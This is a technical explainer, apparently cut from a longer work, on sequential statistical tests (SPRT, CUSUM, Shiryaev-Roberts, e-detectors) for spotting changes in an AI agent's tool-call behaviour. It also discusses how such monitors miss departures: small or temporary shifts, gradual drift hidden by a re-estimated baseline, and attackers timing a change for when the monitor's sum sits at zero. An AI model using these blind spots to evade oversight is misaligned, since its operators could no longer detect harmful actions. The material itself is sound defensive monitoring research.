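D(P1||P0) ≈ δ²/(2p(1 − p)).

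A small departure weakens the evidence in two ways. Each score is small, roughly in proportion to δ, because P1 and P0 assign similar probabilities to each kind of call. The departed agent also produces positive scores only slightly more often than the normal agent, by a margin proportional to δ. The average score is proportional to the product of the two, and so roughly to δ².

Each row of the table shows the expected wait, leaving out overshoot, for a one-sided test designed for that row's rate at an alpha of 1%. The last column shows how many more network calls the agent makes during that wait than the approved agent would have made.

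| Rate after the departure | Divergence (nats per call) | Quadratic approximation | Expected wait (calls) | Extra network calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0267 | 0.0408 | 172 | 7 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 0.0102 | 581 | 12 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | 2,079 | 21 |
| 2.5% | 0.00059 | 0.00064 | 7,787 | 39 |
| 2.1% | 0.000025 | 0.000026 | about 183,000 | 183 |

The approximation is inaccurate when the rate triples, but it improves quickly as the departure shrinks. Halving the departure from one percentage point to half a point makes the wait 3.7 times as long, close to the factor of four that an inverse-square relationship would give.

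The last column rises because detection time grows faster than the departure shrinks. If each extra network call leaks one customer record, an agent that makes a few extra calls a day leaks fewer records per day than one that makes many, but it leaks more in total before the test raises an alarm.

A fixed-sample test also needs more calls when the divergence is smaller. To tell 4% from 2% with an alpha of 1% and a beta of 5%, it needs about 1,050 calls, while the two-sided SPRT needs about 527 before overshoot. The SPRT still saves about half the calls by stopping early, but both tests need more than three times as many calls as they do to tell 6% from 2%.

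The divergence also depends on the baseline rate, through the factor p(1 − p). A rise from 50% to 52% has a divergence of only 0.0008 nats, so detecting it takes about 5,750 calls on average, ten times as many as a rise from 2% to 4%. Operators who can choose what to record will therefore detect a rise of a given size much sooner if they track behaviours that are rare in the approved agent.

For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of m in the mean has a divergence of exactly m²/2. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 1974 result by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund for a test that needs about 2 ln(1/alpha)/m² observations, as the formula predicts. This figure assumes that the operator knows m. A test that must allow for arbitrarily small unknown shifts needs somewhat more observations.

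### How much the wait varies

An expected wait of 187 calls is a poor guide to any particular run. By call 172, chance has given S_n a standard deviation of 3.55 nats. At an average climb of 0.0267 nats per call, it takes 133 calls to make up 3.55 nats, so the detection time has a standard deviation of about 133 calls. In general, the variance of the detection time is roughly

ln(1/alpha) × (variance of one score) / D(P1||P0)³.

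Deep and Agrawal (2026), in *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing*, prove a result of this form for a harder problem, in which the observations lie between 0 and 1 and the operator tests their mean without knowing the shape of their distribution. As alpha shrinks, the distribution of the suitably scaled stopping time approaches a normal distribution. They note that the corresponding results for sums of independent log-likelihood ratios are classical. They study the spread of the stopping time because, in monitoring a safety metric, a test with a short average wait may still be unsatisfactory if it has an appreciable chance of stopping very late.

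At an alpha of 1%, the normal curve is a crude approximation. With a mean of 172 calls and a standard deviation of 133, it puts about 10% of alarms before the first call. The real distribution has a long right tail. Tracking the probability of each possible count of network calls shows that half of the alarms come by about call 150, while roughly one run in ten lasts beyond call 360. A stricter alpha makes the wait longer but less variable relative to its mean. At 0.01%, the mean doubles to 344 calls, before accounting for overshoot, while the standard deviation rises only to 188.

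The average detection time can also be misleadingly long. Agrawal and colleagues construct a test on normal data that computes a delay from the first observation and waits that long before proceeding as usual. Under any departure, the test raises an alarm with probability one, and as alpha shrinks, the ratio of its detection time to ln(1/alpha) approaches the ideal value on almost every run. Yet its expected detection time is infinite at every alpha, because the delay grows so steeply with the size of the first observation that rare long delays dominate the average.

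For operators who need an answer by a fixed point, the relevant measure is therefore the probability of detection by then. By call 100, the one-sided SPRT has flagged about 29% of departed agents. A test that waits until call 100 and declares a departure if seven or more of the calls were network calls would catch 39%, with a false-alarm probability of 0.4%. The SPRT catches fewer by that point because its 1% allowance for false alarms is spread over an unlimited run, but it eventually catches the remaining departed agents if they keep running.

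### A limit for every test

The formula so far describes one kind of test. A general inequality limits how much sooner any other analysis of the same calls could detect a departure.

Take any test that eventually stops, and let it raise an alarm with probability r when the true behaviour is Q and with probability alpha when it is P0. Let S_T be the sum of the log-likelihood ratios ln(Q(x)/P0(x)) up to the stopping point. Under Q, consider only the runs that end in an alarm. Among them, the average of e^(−S_T) is alpha/r, because multiplying the probability of a run under Q by e^(−S_T) gives its probability under P0. The exponential curve bends upwards, so e raised to minus the average of S_T is at most the average of e^(−S_T). The average of S_T over these runs is therefore at least ln(r/alpha). The same reasoning gives at least ln((1 − r)/(1 − alpha)) for runs without an alarm. Weighting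 the two by their probabilities and applying Wald's identity,

E(T) × D(Q||P0) ≥ r ln(r/alpha) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − alpha)).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between an alarm that occurs with probability r and one that occurs with probability alpha. The inequality follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which says that reducing data to a summary, here the verdict "alarm" or "no alarm", cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. The bound holds whether the detector is a statistical test, a neural network or a person reading the log, as long as the detector sees only the recorded calls.

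If the test is certain to detect the departure, r is 1 and the right-hand side is ln(1/alpha). With an alpha of 1%, no such test can take fewer than 172 calls on average in the example. Even a 50% chance of detection takes

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats,

or about 60 calls on average. An SPRT with a beta of 50% comes close to this. It accepts the reference as soon as the sum falls to −0.68, which takes only 17 ordinary calls if there is no network call among them, so it wastes little time on the departed agents that it misses. If the new rate is 2.5%, the same 50% chance takes at least 2,730 calls on average.

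With r at 95%, the right-hand side is 4.18 nats and the minimum is 156 calls. Wald's approximation for the two-sided test gave exactly this figure, and Balsubramani explains why in terms of lost information. A verdict keeps all the information about which distribution produced the calls if S_T can be worked out from it. Without overshoot, this would be possible because S_T would have only one value for each verdict. With overshoot, some alarms rest on more evidence than others, and the verdict doesn't show how much. This loss is small in the example. The actual test takes about 170 calls, and the minimum is 169 for its actual false-alarm probability, which is about 0.7% instead of 1%.

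Agrawal and colleagues prove the lower bound for tests that are certain to detect a departure, assuming little more than independent observations from a single distribution. The bound holds even when the reference is a set of distributions, with the divergence to the closest member replacing D(Q||P0). They also show that, as alpha shrinks, the detection time on an individual run cannot stay below the bound's rate, except with probability zero. For a single reference and a single alternative, they confirm that the one-sided SPRT attains this rate. Wald's test therefore achieves a detection time of ln(1/alpha)/D for small alpha, and no test could do better.

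An operator can also use the inequality to check a claim about a detector. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) rearranges the inequality to find how large the divergence must be for a given expected sample size, and credits the version for random stopping times to Kaufmann and coauthors (2016). Suppose a vendor claims that a monitor always detects a certain departure, takes 50 calls on average to do so, and has a false-alarm probability of 1%. The divergence must then be at least 4.61/50 = 0.092 nats per call. If the monitor records only whether each call used the network, and the departure raises the rate of network use from 2% to 6%, the divergence is 0.0267 nats per call and the claim cannot be true.

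### Zero and infinite divergence

When a departure leaves the recorded probabilities unchanged, the left-hand side of the inequality is zero however long the test runs. The right-hand side must then also be zero, which requires r to equal alpha, so any test is equally likely to raise the alarm on departed and normal agents.

The remedy is a more detailed record. Suppose the agent still makes 2% of its calls over the network but has started to contact different servers. In its approved behaviour, 1.9% of all calls went to familiar servers and 0.1% to unfamiliar ones. Now each kind accounts for 1%. A log that shows only whether a call used the network has a divergence of zero. A log that separates the two kinds of server has

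0.01 × ln(0.01/0.019) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) = 0.0166 nats per call,

and the one-sided test needs about 277 calls at an alpha of 1%. By the data-processing inequality, merging categories never raises the divergence, so splitting them never lowers it. But splitting also obliges the operator to estimate smaller probabilities, such as the 0.1% here, and an error in P0 can raise the false-alarm rate.

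At the other extreme, if the approved agent never uses the network, D(P1||P0) is infinite and ln(1/alpha)/D is zero. Detection still takes time, because the departed agent has to make a network call first. If 6% of its calls use the network, the first one comes at call 17 on average. Clearing a normal agent takes longer, because with a beta of 5% the operator has to see 49 calls in a row that don't use the network.

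Operators rarely know that a probability is exactly zero. If an agent made no network calls in 1,000 approved calls, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. An operator who sets it to zero will raise a false alarm on the first legitimate network call. Setting it to 0.1% avoids this but slows detection modestly. A network call then scores ln(0.06/0.001) = 4.09, just short of the 4.61 needed for an alarm at an alpha of 1%, so an alarm takes at least two network calls.

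## Departures that begin partway through

An SPRT tests whether an agent's behaviour had already departed from the reference distribution when the record began. An operator watching an agent at work wants to know whether a system that used to behave normally has changed, a question Xie treats as central to monitoring deployed language models. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection, or quickest change detection, and call the moment when the departure begins the changepoint.

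An SPRT is bad at detecting departures that begin partway through. After 1,000 normal calls, S_n is about −18.9, give or take about 5. If the agent's behaviour departs from the reference at that point, the one-sided test with an alpha of 1% has to rise 23.5 nats instead of 4.61, which takes about 878 calls instead of 172. After a million normal calls, detection would take about 700,000 more. The two-sided test does no better because by call 1,000 it has almost certainly accepted the reference and stopped.

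One remedy is to cut the record into blocks and test each separately. Flammia, Khitrin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection*, consider this for quantum computers, whose calibration drifts, and object that the test can decide only at the end of a block. If the operator keeps repeating the fixed-sample test of 320 calls, with an alpha of 1% and a beta of 5%, false alarms come about once every 32,000 calls. A departure usually begins in the middle of a block, where the normal calls before it dilute the evidence, and the average delay before detection is roughly 330 calls.

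### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge working on industrial quality control, published a rule that needs no blocks. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as the SPRT but never lets the total fall below zero:

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ln(P1(x_n)/P0(x_n))), with W_0 = 0.

The CUSUM raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold h. An ordinary call lowers W_n by 0.042, but never below zero, so there is never a large deficit to make up when a departure begins. In the running example, W_n is at zero a little under half the time under normal behaviour.

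The rule is equivalent to an SPRT with its lower threshold at zero, restarted whenever it accepts the reference. It also searches over every possible start time, because W_n is the largest sum of scores over any run of calls ending at call n, or zero if all those sums are negative. This is the same as starting a one-sided SPRT at every call and raising the alarm when any of these tests reaches h, but the operator only has to store W_n.

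If the first invented stream, which is 71 calls long with its first network call at position 12, follows a thousand normal calls, S_n rises only from −18.9 to about −13.8 by the end of the stream. A CUSUM that is at zero when the stream begins reaches 5.48. This is 0.46 more than the SPRT reaches when run on the same stream alone, because the CUSUM stays at zero during the eleven ordinary calls at the start, which lower the SPRT's sum.

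The last time the CUSUM was at zero also gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of when the departure began. Flammia and colleagues would use this estimate to decide which computations to discard and rerun, and an operator could use it to decide which of an agent's actions to review. In the stream, the CUSUM is last at zero at call 11, so the estimate is call 12, although the departure began at call 1. In this kind of record, the estimated start is always a network call, because no other call can raise the sum above zero. A careful reviewer would start somewhat before the estimated call.

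### Run length and delay

A CUSUM left running on a normal agent will eventually raise a false alarm, because it keeps restarting its test. No fixed threshold can therefore limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Page instead measured false alarms by the *average run length*, the mean number of observations before a false alarm when behaviour stays normal. If the operator restarts the CUSUM after each alarm, the false-alarm rate is the reciprocal of the average run length.

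The *detection delay* is the number of observations between the start of a departure and the alarm. It depends on when the departure begins and on what the record looked like just before. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, no rule minimises the expected delay for every start time at once, so Gary Lorden in 1971 chose to judge rules by their worst case. For each start time and each possible record before it, one takes the expected delay, and the *worst-case delay* is the largest of these. Lorden proved that if the average run length is at least γ, then for large γ

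worst-case delay ≥ about ln(γ)/D(P1||P0),

and that a CUSUM with its threshold at ln(γ) attains this limit to first order. The expression has the same form as the SPRT's, with the run length in place of 1/alpha. In 1986 George Moustakides removed the restriction to large γ. If the operator sets the threshold so that the average run length is exactly γ, no rule with the same or a longer run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

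For one false alarm per 10,000 calls, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of ln(10,000)/0.0267, or about 344 calls. At a million calls a day, that false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms daily, which may be too many for a busy service.

The figure of 344 is cautious in this example. A threshold of ln(10,000) = 9.21 guarantees a run length of at least 10,000 calls, but a renewal-theory calculation puts the actual run length at about three quarters of a million. The guaranteed figure is much lower because it is based on counting each start time as a separate opportunity for a false alarm, although a chance cluster of network calls makes dozens of neighbouring start times look suspicious together. An operator who knows P0 can calculate the run length and lower the threshold until the run length is only as long as necessary. The third and fourth columns of the table show the approximate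 results.

| Average run length (calls) | Delay by Lorden's formula (calls) | Threshold giving this run length | Worst-case delay at that threshold (calls) | False alarms a day at a million calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 344 | 4.9 | 160 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 430 | 7.2 | 245 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 517 | 9.5 | 330 | 1 |

The formula is too high by about 185 calls in every row. This is consistent with Lorden's limit, which is unaffected by any error that stays constant as γ grows, but it means his formula can't rule out a claimed delay of 200 calls at a run length of 10,000. At a run length of 32,000, which matches the block test's, the CUSUM's worst-case delay is about 205 calls, compared with the block test's average of 330.

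Cutting false alarms from 100 a day to one adds about 170 calls of delay. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a normally distributed stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations after the change, while a threshold of 1 would have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

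Some statisticians think Lorden's worst-case measure is too pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable record before the change. Moshe Pollak proposed averaging over the earlier record and taking the worst case only over start times. According to Xie and colleagues, the two measures give the same value for the CUSUM, but they can rank other rules differently. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, defends Lorden's measure because it allows what has already happened to trigger the change. Pollak's measure assumes that the timing of the change does not depend on the observations.

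Lorden's assumption is often the realistic one for an AI agent. A malicious web page can cause a departure only after the agent has fetched it, and the record includes that fetch as a network call. An attacker who can see the monitor's output might also wait until W_n is zero to start the departure. Moustakides warns that a researcher who picks the start time in a simulation without regard to the data favours rules designed for that case.

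### Adding up the possible start times

The CUSUM keeps only the start time with the strongest evidence. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

R_n = (1 + R_(n−1)) × P1(x_n)/P0(x_n), with R_0 = 0.

The gambling interpretation of the one-sided SPRT also applies to this rule. Suppose a new gambler arrives before every call with one dollar and starts betting that the agent has just departed. R_n is the gamblers' combined wealth after n calls. While the agent behaves normally, the bets are fair, so the expected total is n dollars, the amount the gamblers brought. Likewise, at a stopping time with a finite mean, the expected total in dollars equals the expected number of calls. If the operator raises the alarm when the total reaches 10,000 dollars, the gamblers hold at least that much at the alarm, so the average run length is at least 10,000 calls.

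The CUSUM uses only the largest of the likelihood ratios that Shiryaev-Roberts adds together, one for each possible starting point. At the same threshold it therefore never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev-Roberts, so the same guaranteed minimum run length applies, and its actual run length is far above that minimum. In the running example, a Shiryaev-Roberts threshold of 10,000 gives an actual run length of about 14,000 calls, while the equivalent CUSUM threshold gives the three quarters of a million mentioned earlier.

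*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) turns the gambling argument into a general method. It builds on the *e-process*, a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value under the reference is at most 1 at every stopping time. A likelihood ratio is one example, but e-processes also exist for problems in which nobody can write down a likelihood. The operator starts a new e-process at every observation and takes their sum or maximum. The result is an *e-detector*, a nonnegative running quantity whose expected value under the reference, at any stopping time, is at most the expected number of observations so far. Raising the alarm when the e-detector reaches γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ, by the same argument as for the gamblers.

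P0 can be a set of distributions rather than a single one. Suppose the operator knows only that the approved agent's chance of making a network call varies with the task and is never above 2%. If the chance at a given call is q, the average multiplier is 3q + 0.959(1 − q), which is at most 1 whenever q is at most 2%. The run-length guarantee therefore holds however the chance varies within that limit. But if the approved rate is actually 3%, the run length of a CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 falls from about 750,000 calls to about 10,000.

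Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using their points margin in each game from 2010 to 2018. They defined poor form as an average margin of −1 or less and looked for a rise above +1, assuming only that no margin would exceed 80 points. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. An operator could monitor an agent's task scores the same way, since they also have known limits and no obvious probability model.

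When the operator cannot calculate the run length, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum rather than the maximum, because at the same threshold it detects changes at least as early. When both rules have the same actual run length, neither is always better. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a 2009 comparison in which CUSUM had the shorter expected delay for changes that came early and Shiryaev-Roberts for changes that came late. All these methods need some description of normal behaviour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the framework to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class.

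### A false-alarm probability or a false-alarm rate

Some operators may want the stronger guarantee of the one-sided SPRT, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show how to keep that guarantee when the start time is unknown. The gamblers' opening stakes must total at most one dollar, instead of being one dollar each. For instance, the gambler who arrives before call k could bring 1/(k(k + 1)) dollars. By Ville's inequality, their combined wealth then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars on a normal agent.

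Gamblers who arrive later start with less money, so later departures take longer to detect. The gambler who arrives after 1,000 normal calls starts with about a millionth of a dollar and needs 18.4 nats of evidence, or about 690 calls, to reach 100 dollars alone. The gambler who arrives after a million normal calls needs about 1,200 calls, compared with 700,000 for the plain one-sided test. The delay grows with the logarithm of the start time and has no upper limit, whereas a CUSUM's worst-case delay does not depend on how long the agent has been running.

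Whether to limit the false-alarm probability or the false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If the response is hard to reverse, such as withdrawing the agent for good or accusing a supplier of changing the model, limiting the probability is better, because even one false alarm is a serious failure. If a reviewer checks each alarm, dismisses the false ones and restarts the monitor, limiting the rate is better, because the rate directly describes the reviewer's workload and limiting it keeps the detection delay short.

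When the threshold is high, the time to a CUSUM's first false alarm is approximately exponential, according to Xie and colleagues. If the average run length is 10,000 calls, a normal agent therefore has about a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm within 1,000 calls and a 63% chance within 10,000. The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit it is measured over. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, points out that a 1% chance of a false alarm per generated text of about 120 tokens requires a rate near 0.01% per token.

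### What a prior on the start time buys

Albert Shiryaev's rule treats the start time as random. The operator supplies a probability ρ that a departure begins at any given call, provided that none has begun already. After each call, Bayes' rule gives the probability p_n that the agent has departed by now. First the operator allows for a new departure:

p̃ = p_n + (1 − p_n)ρ.

Then the next call's likelihood ratio, L, updates the result:

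p_(n+1) = p̃L/(p̃L + 1 − p̃).

The alarm comes when this probability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 99%, each alarm has at most a 1% chance of being false, given what the operator knew at the time, so at most 1% of alarms are false overall. Neither a run length nor a classical false-alarm probability gives this figure, because neither accounts for how common departures are. Among rules with the same probability of a false alarm, Shiryaev's has the shortest average delay.

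A prior also supplies a little evidence of its own. As the permitted false-alarm probability alpha shrinks, the average delay approaches

ln(1/alpha)/(D(P1||P0) + |ln(1 − ρ)|).

If departures begin once in 1,000 calls on average, the prior adds 0.001 nats per call to the 0.0267 from the data, which would shorten a wait of 172 calls to 166. The actual wait is well above either figure because the probability that a departure has begun starts very low, and the formula ignores the time it takes to rise. The prior speeds up detection much only if departures are believed to be frequent. At one in 50 calls, for example, it adds 0.020 nats per call.

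The 1% figure depends on ρ being accurate. If the operator sets ρ at one in 1,000 but departures actually begin once in 100,000 calls, roughly half of the alarms in the running example would be false. As ρ tends to zero, Shiryaev's statistic, suitably scaled, becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts sum, which is a reasonable choice for operators who have no idea how often departures occur.

Operators may know more about when an agent's behaviour is likely to change than about how often it does. A change is more likely when a supplier updates the model or when the agent reads a document from outside. Moustakides extends Lorden's measure to changes that can begin only at observable moments like these, and suggests that knowing the moments should allow faster detection than CUSUM. He derives the optimal rule for a change in the drift of a Brownian motion, but the corresponding problem for logs of tool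 calls remains open.

### Gradual and temporary departures

Suppose the agent's network-call rate climbs steadily from 2% to 6% over 4,000 calls, instead of switching from P0 to P1 at a single call and staying there, as assumed so far. A CUSUM designed for 6% has no upward drift until the rate passes 3.65%, after about 1,650 calls. By then the agent has made about 14 more network calls than an approved agent would have. After a sudden jump to 6%, the excess is only about six by the time the CUSUM raises an alarm. At its average pace, the sum then needs roughly another 900 calls to reach a threshold of 4.9, although random variation will often push it over sooner.

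Updating the baseline can hide the drift completely. If the operator keeps re-estimating P0 from the latest 1,000 calls, the estimate lags the true rate by only half a percentage point throughout the climb. When the true rate is 6%, the monitor compares it with a reference of 5.5%. The operator can avoid this by keeping the original reference and running a second CUSUM against it, but legitimate changes in the agent's work will then cause more alarms.

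Xie and colleagues describe methods for departures that pass through several stages before settling. In their example, a power line fails and the generators' response goes through a series of temporary phases. The dynamic CUSUM and its weighted version assume a known distribution for each phase and search over the start time and the unknown length of each phase. Both need only a simple update at each observation. The weighted version is optimal to first order for long run lengths, and the unweighted version is too under some conditions. An operator could approximate a steady climb with phases at 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, but would have to anticipate the path.

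A temporary departure can end before the monitor has enough evidence to detect it. Suppose the agent makes network calls at the 6% rate for 60 calls and then goes back to 2%. Those 60 calls produce 1.6 nats of evidence on average, about a third of the 4.9-nat threshold. A CUSUM that starts from zero detects the departure during those calls about one time in eight. Afterwards, normal calls tend to lower the CUSUM, so waiting longer adds little chance of detection. A single short departure may well go undetected, though repeated ones give the monitor more chances.

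When a departure is temporary, the aim is to detect it before it ends, and a short expected delay does not ensure that. The Shewhart chart, an older quality-control method, compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, its likelihood-ratio version maximises the probability of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. The chart is useless for single tool calls because it could only raise an alarm at every network call or at none. When applied to batches, it does not use data from earlier batches, so it does worse than CUSUM on small departures that last.

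Some temporary departures are harmless, and the operator may want the monitor to detect when they end. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) considers charts that keep running and can signal first that behaviour has departed and later that it has returned to normal. Xie and colleagues review other research on detectors that raise an alarm for a critical change but not for a nuisance change. The agent that starts consulting its company's new documentation website has undergone a nuisance change, but the operator can ignore it only if it looks different from a harmful change in the record.

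## When the departed behaviour is not known in advance

Wald's test needs P1, which an operator can rarely supply. The operator can estimate P0 by running the approved agent, but cannot sample a departure that has not happened yet. A malicious document, a new model version and a broken tool might each change the network-call rate by a different amount, so the 6% in the running example is a guess. A bad guess leaves the false-alarm guarantee intact but can delay or prevent detection.

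### What a wrong guess costs

When the true behaviour is Q, the score of a call is ln(P1(x)/P0(x)), which equals ln(Q(x)/P0(x)) − ln(Q(x)/P1(x)). Averaging under Q gives

average score = D(Q||P0) − D(Q||P1).

In a test built for Q, the sum of log-likelihood ratios would rise by an average of D(Q||P0) nats per call. Guessing P1 instead reduces that average by D(Q||P1), so the sum rises on average only if Q is closer to P1 than to P0 in KL divergence. If Q is closer to P0, the one-sided test may never raise an alarm, as *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) points out.

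Suppose the operator builds the test for a rate of 6%, but the agent departs to 4%. The average score per call is the divergence of 4% from the reference rate minus its divergence from 6%, which is 0.00793 − 0.00399 = 0.00394 nats. This is about half the average score of a test built for 4%, so the expected wait at an alpha of 1% is about 1,170 calls instead of 581. If the agent departs to 3.65%, the two divergences are equal and the sum of the scores has no drift. At 3%, the sum falls by 0.0075 nats per call on average.

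The table gives the expected wait in calls at an alpha of 1%, before overshoot.

| Rate the test is built for | True rate 3% | True rate 4% | True rate 6% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,079 | 723 | 314 | 147 |
| 4% | 5,802 | 581 | 207 | 91 |
| 6% | sum falls | 1,169 | 172 | 64 |
| 10% | sum falls | sum falls | 279 | 55 |

Overestimating the new rate delays detection more than underestimating it. A test built for 4% needs 35 extra calls to detect a rate of 6%, while a test built for 6% needs nearly 600 extra calls to detect a rate of 4%. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the operator knows only a range for the new rate, a CUSUM on yes/no outcomes has the shortest worst-case delay, to first order, when it is built for the lowest rate in that range. The operator still has to decide which departures are too small to matter.

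A guess at P1 can also fail completely if it gives a possible behaviour zero probability. Suppose the operator estimates P1 from a few records of compromised agents. If none of those agents asked a user for confirmation, the operator might give confirmation requests a probability of zero. The first such request then makes the likelihood ratio zero, and no later evidence can raise it again. The operator can avoid this by giving every behaviour the monitor can record a small positive probability under P1.

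### Counters that miss a partial failure

Some AI agents store the answer to a problem they have solved and reuse it in one step when the problem recurs. The stored answer becomes stale if the underlying facts change. Agents often decide whether to keep the answer by counting its successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues study this count as a mistuned detector that people build without realising it.

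One detector keeps a counter that rises by one at each failure, falls by one at each success and never goes below zero, and it retires the memory when the counter reaches a threshold. Zhou and colleagues show that this counter is exactly a CUSUM, up to a constant factor, for one particular change. If a healthy memory fails 5% of the time, that change is a rise to 95%. But a change in the facts may affect only some of the questions a memory answers, and raise its failure rate to, for example, 25%. The counter then still tends to fall, because 25% diverges less from 5% (0.225 nats) than from 95% (1.697 nats).

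How the detection delay grows depends on the sign of the average score after the change. If the average is positive, the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length. If it is zero, the delay grows with the square of that logarithm, and if it is negative, with a power of the run length. For the change from 5% to 25%, the power is 0.373. At an average run length of about 160,000 uses, the equal-weight counter takes 232 uses to detect the change, while a CUSUM that gives a failure the weight of seven successes takes 41. At about three million uses, the weighted CUSUM takes 54 and is 13 times as fast as the equal-weight counter.

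A CUSUM eventually raises an alarm even when the average score is negative, because each reset allows another chance for an unlikely run of failures to push the statistic over the threshold. Zhou and colleagues point this out, correcting earlier work that had claimed the delay was infinite. In the tool-call example, a CUSUM built for a 6% failure rate with a threshold of 9.21 detects that rate in about 320 calls and a 3% rate in about 10,000. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 86 calls to the delay at 6% but more than doubles the delay at 3%.

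Counters without a floor at zero can miss a partial failure. ExpeL, an agent that keeps a list of lessons from its own experience, starts each lesson with two points and deletes it at zero. ACE, which keeps a set of notes for a language model, flags a note when its harmful uses at least equal its helpful ones. Assuming one vote per verified use, a memory that fails 25% of the time has at least an 89% chance of never being deleted by ExpeL and at least a 50% chance of never being flagged by ACE. Successes from before the change act like the deficit that an SPRT builds up during normal behaviour.

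Zhou and colleagues also ran these rules on five open models that answered questions from a knowledge base whose facts they edited. The two counters left about half of the 156 stale memories in service at the end, while a likelihood-ratio CUSUM left 2%. Most of this gap relates to missing floors and equal weights in general, because the stale memories there failed most of the time. On 217 cases of real partial staleness, the equal-weight CUSUM needed only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses as the best weighting they tested, a far smaller penalty than in the 5%-to-25% example. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and every audited answer could be checked exactly, which most operators cannot do.

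### Averaging over alternatives

Instead of betting everything on one P1, the operator can spread the bet. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins used this approach in 1968, according to *Nearly Minimax One-Sided Mixture-Based Sequential Tests* (2011). The operator lists several alternatives, gives each a weight w_i so that the weights add up to 1, and averages their likelihood ratios L_n,i after n calls:

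M_n = Σ w_i L_n,i.

This is like a gambler splitting one dollar among several strategies. When the agent behaves normally, each strategy makes only fair bets, so the combined wealth is also a test martingale. Raising an alarm when that wealth reaches 1/alpha therefore still keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below alpha.

The terms in the sum are all nonnegative, so the mixture M_n is at least w_i L_n,i for each alternative i. Its logarithm is therefore never more than ln(1/w_i) nats below ln L_n,i, the log statistic of the test built for that alternative.

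Suppose a mixture gives rates of 3%, 4%, 6% and 10% a weight of 1/4 each. Its log-likelihood ratio is then at most ln 4 = 1.386 nats below that of whichever of the four tests has the right rate. At an alpha of 1%, the mixture raises the alarm no later than that test would with a threshold of 5.99 instead of 4.61. Ignoring overshoot, the expected waits at the four rates are therefore at most 2,705, 755, 224 and 71 calls. At 6%, the mixture needs at most 52 more calls than the test for that rate, but it never drifts the wrong way at 3% or 4%.

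The first invented stream had seven network calls in 71 calls. At call 71, the likelihood ratios for the four rates are

| Alternative | Likelihood ratio | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.9 | 2% |
| 4% | 34.2 | 6% |
| 6% | 151.9 | 29% |
| 10% | 335.6 | 63% |

Their average is 133, which exceeds 100, so the mixture raises the alarm at call 71, just as the test for 6% did. Most of the evidence comes from the 10% alternative because nearly 10% of the calls in the stream are network calls.

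Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2012), in *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses*, prove that for a finite list of alternatives, a mixture with any positive weights has the shortest possible expected wait under each alternative, up to a constant, as the error probabilities shrink. People often call the weights a prior, but the guarantee holds even if the weights don't reflect anyone's beliefs. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) stresses that the choice of weights affects the test's power and how easy it is to compute, but not its false-alarm guarantee. An operator who thinks 4% is the likeliest departure can give it a weight of 70% and the others 10% each. This lowers the maximum loss at 4% to 0.36 nats and raises it to 2.30 nats at the others.

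The operator can also average over a continuous range. Suppose each record is a response length with a standard deviation of 1, and the departure shifts the mean by an unknown amount. Averaging over all shifts with a standard normal weighting gives, as Agrawal and colleagues work out,

ln M_n = n²m²/(2(n + 1)) − ½ ln(n + 1),

where m is the observed average of the lengths, measured from the reference mean. The ½ ln(n + 1) is the main cost of not knowing the shift. If the observed average is exactly half a standard deviation, M_n reaches 100 after about 54 responses, compared with 37 for a test that knows the shift.

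No method entirely removes the extra wait caused by not knowing the departed behaviour in advance. Agrawal and colleagues show that, if departures may be arbitrarily small, the expected wait at a fixed alpha must grow as (1/D) × ln ln(1/D) along most sequences of ever-smaller departures, where D is the divergence from the reference. This holds for any test that is certain to detect every departure, provided the departures approach one fixed reference. The ln ln(1/D) factor grows so slowly that the 1/D factor matters far more in practice.

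A badly spread weighting can delay detection further. If the operator spreads the weight evenly over all rates from 2% to 100%, only about 1% of it lies between 2% and 3%, so the test needs about 4.6 nats of extra evidence to detect a departure to 2.5%. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026) studies this problem for bounded scores. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the weight near "no departure" for the expected wait to match a theoretical benchmark for both large and small departures.

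### Estimating the alternative from past calls

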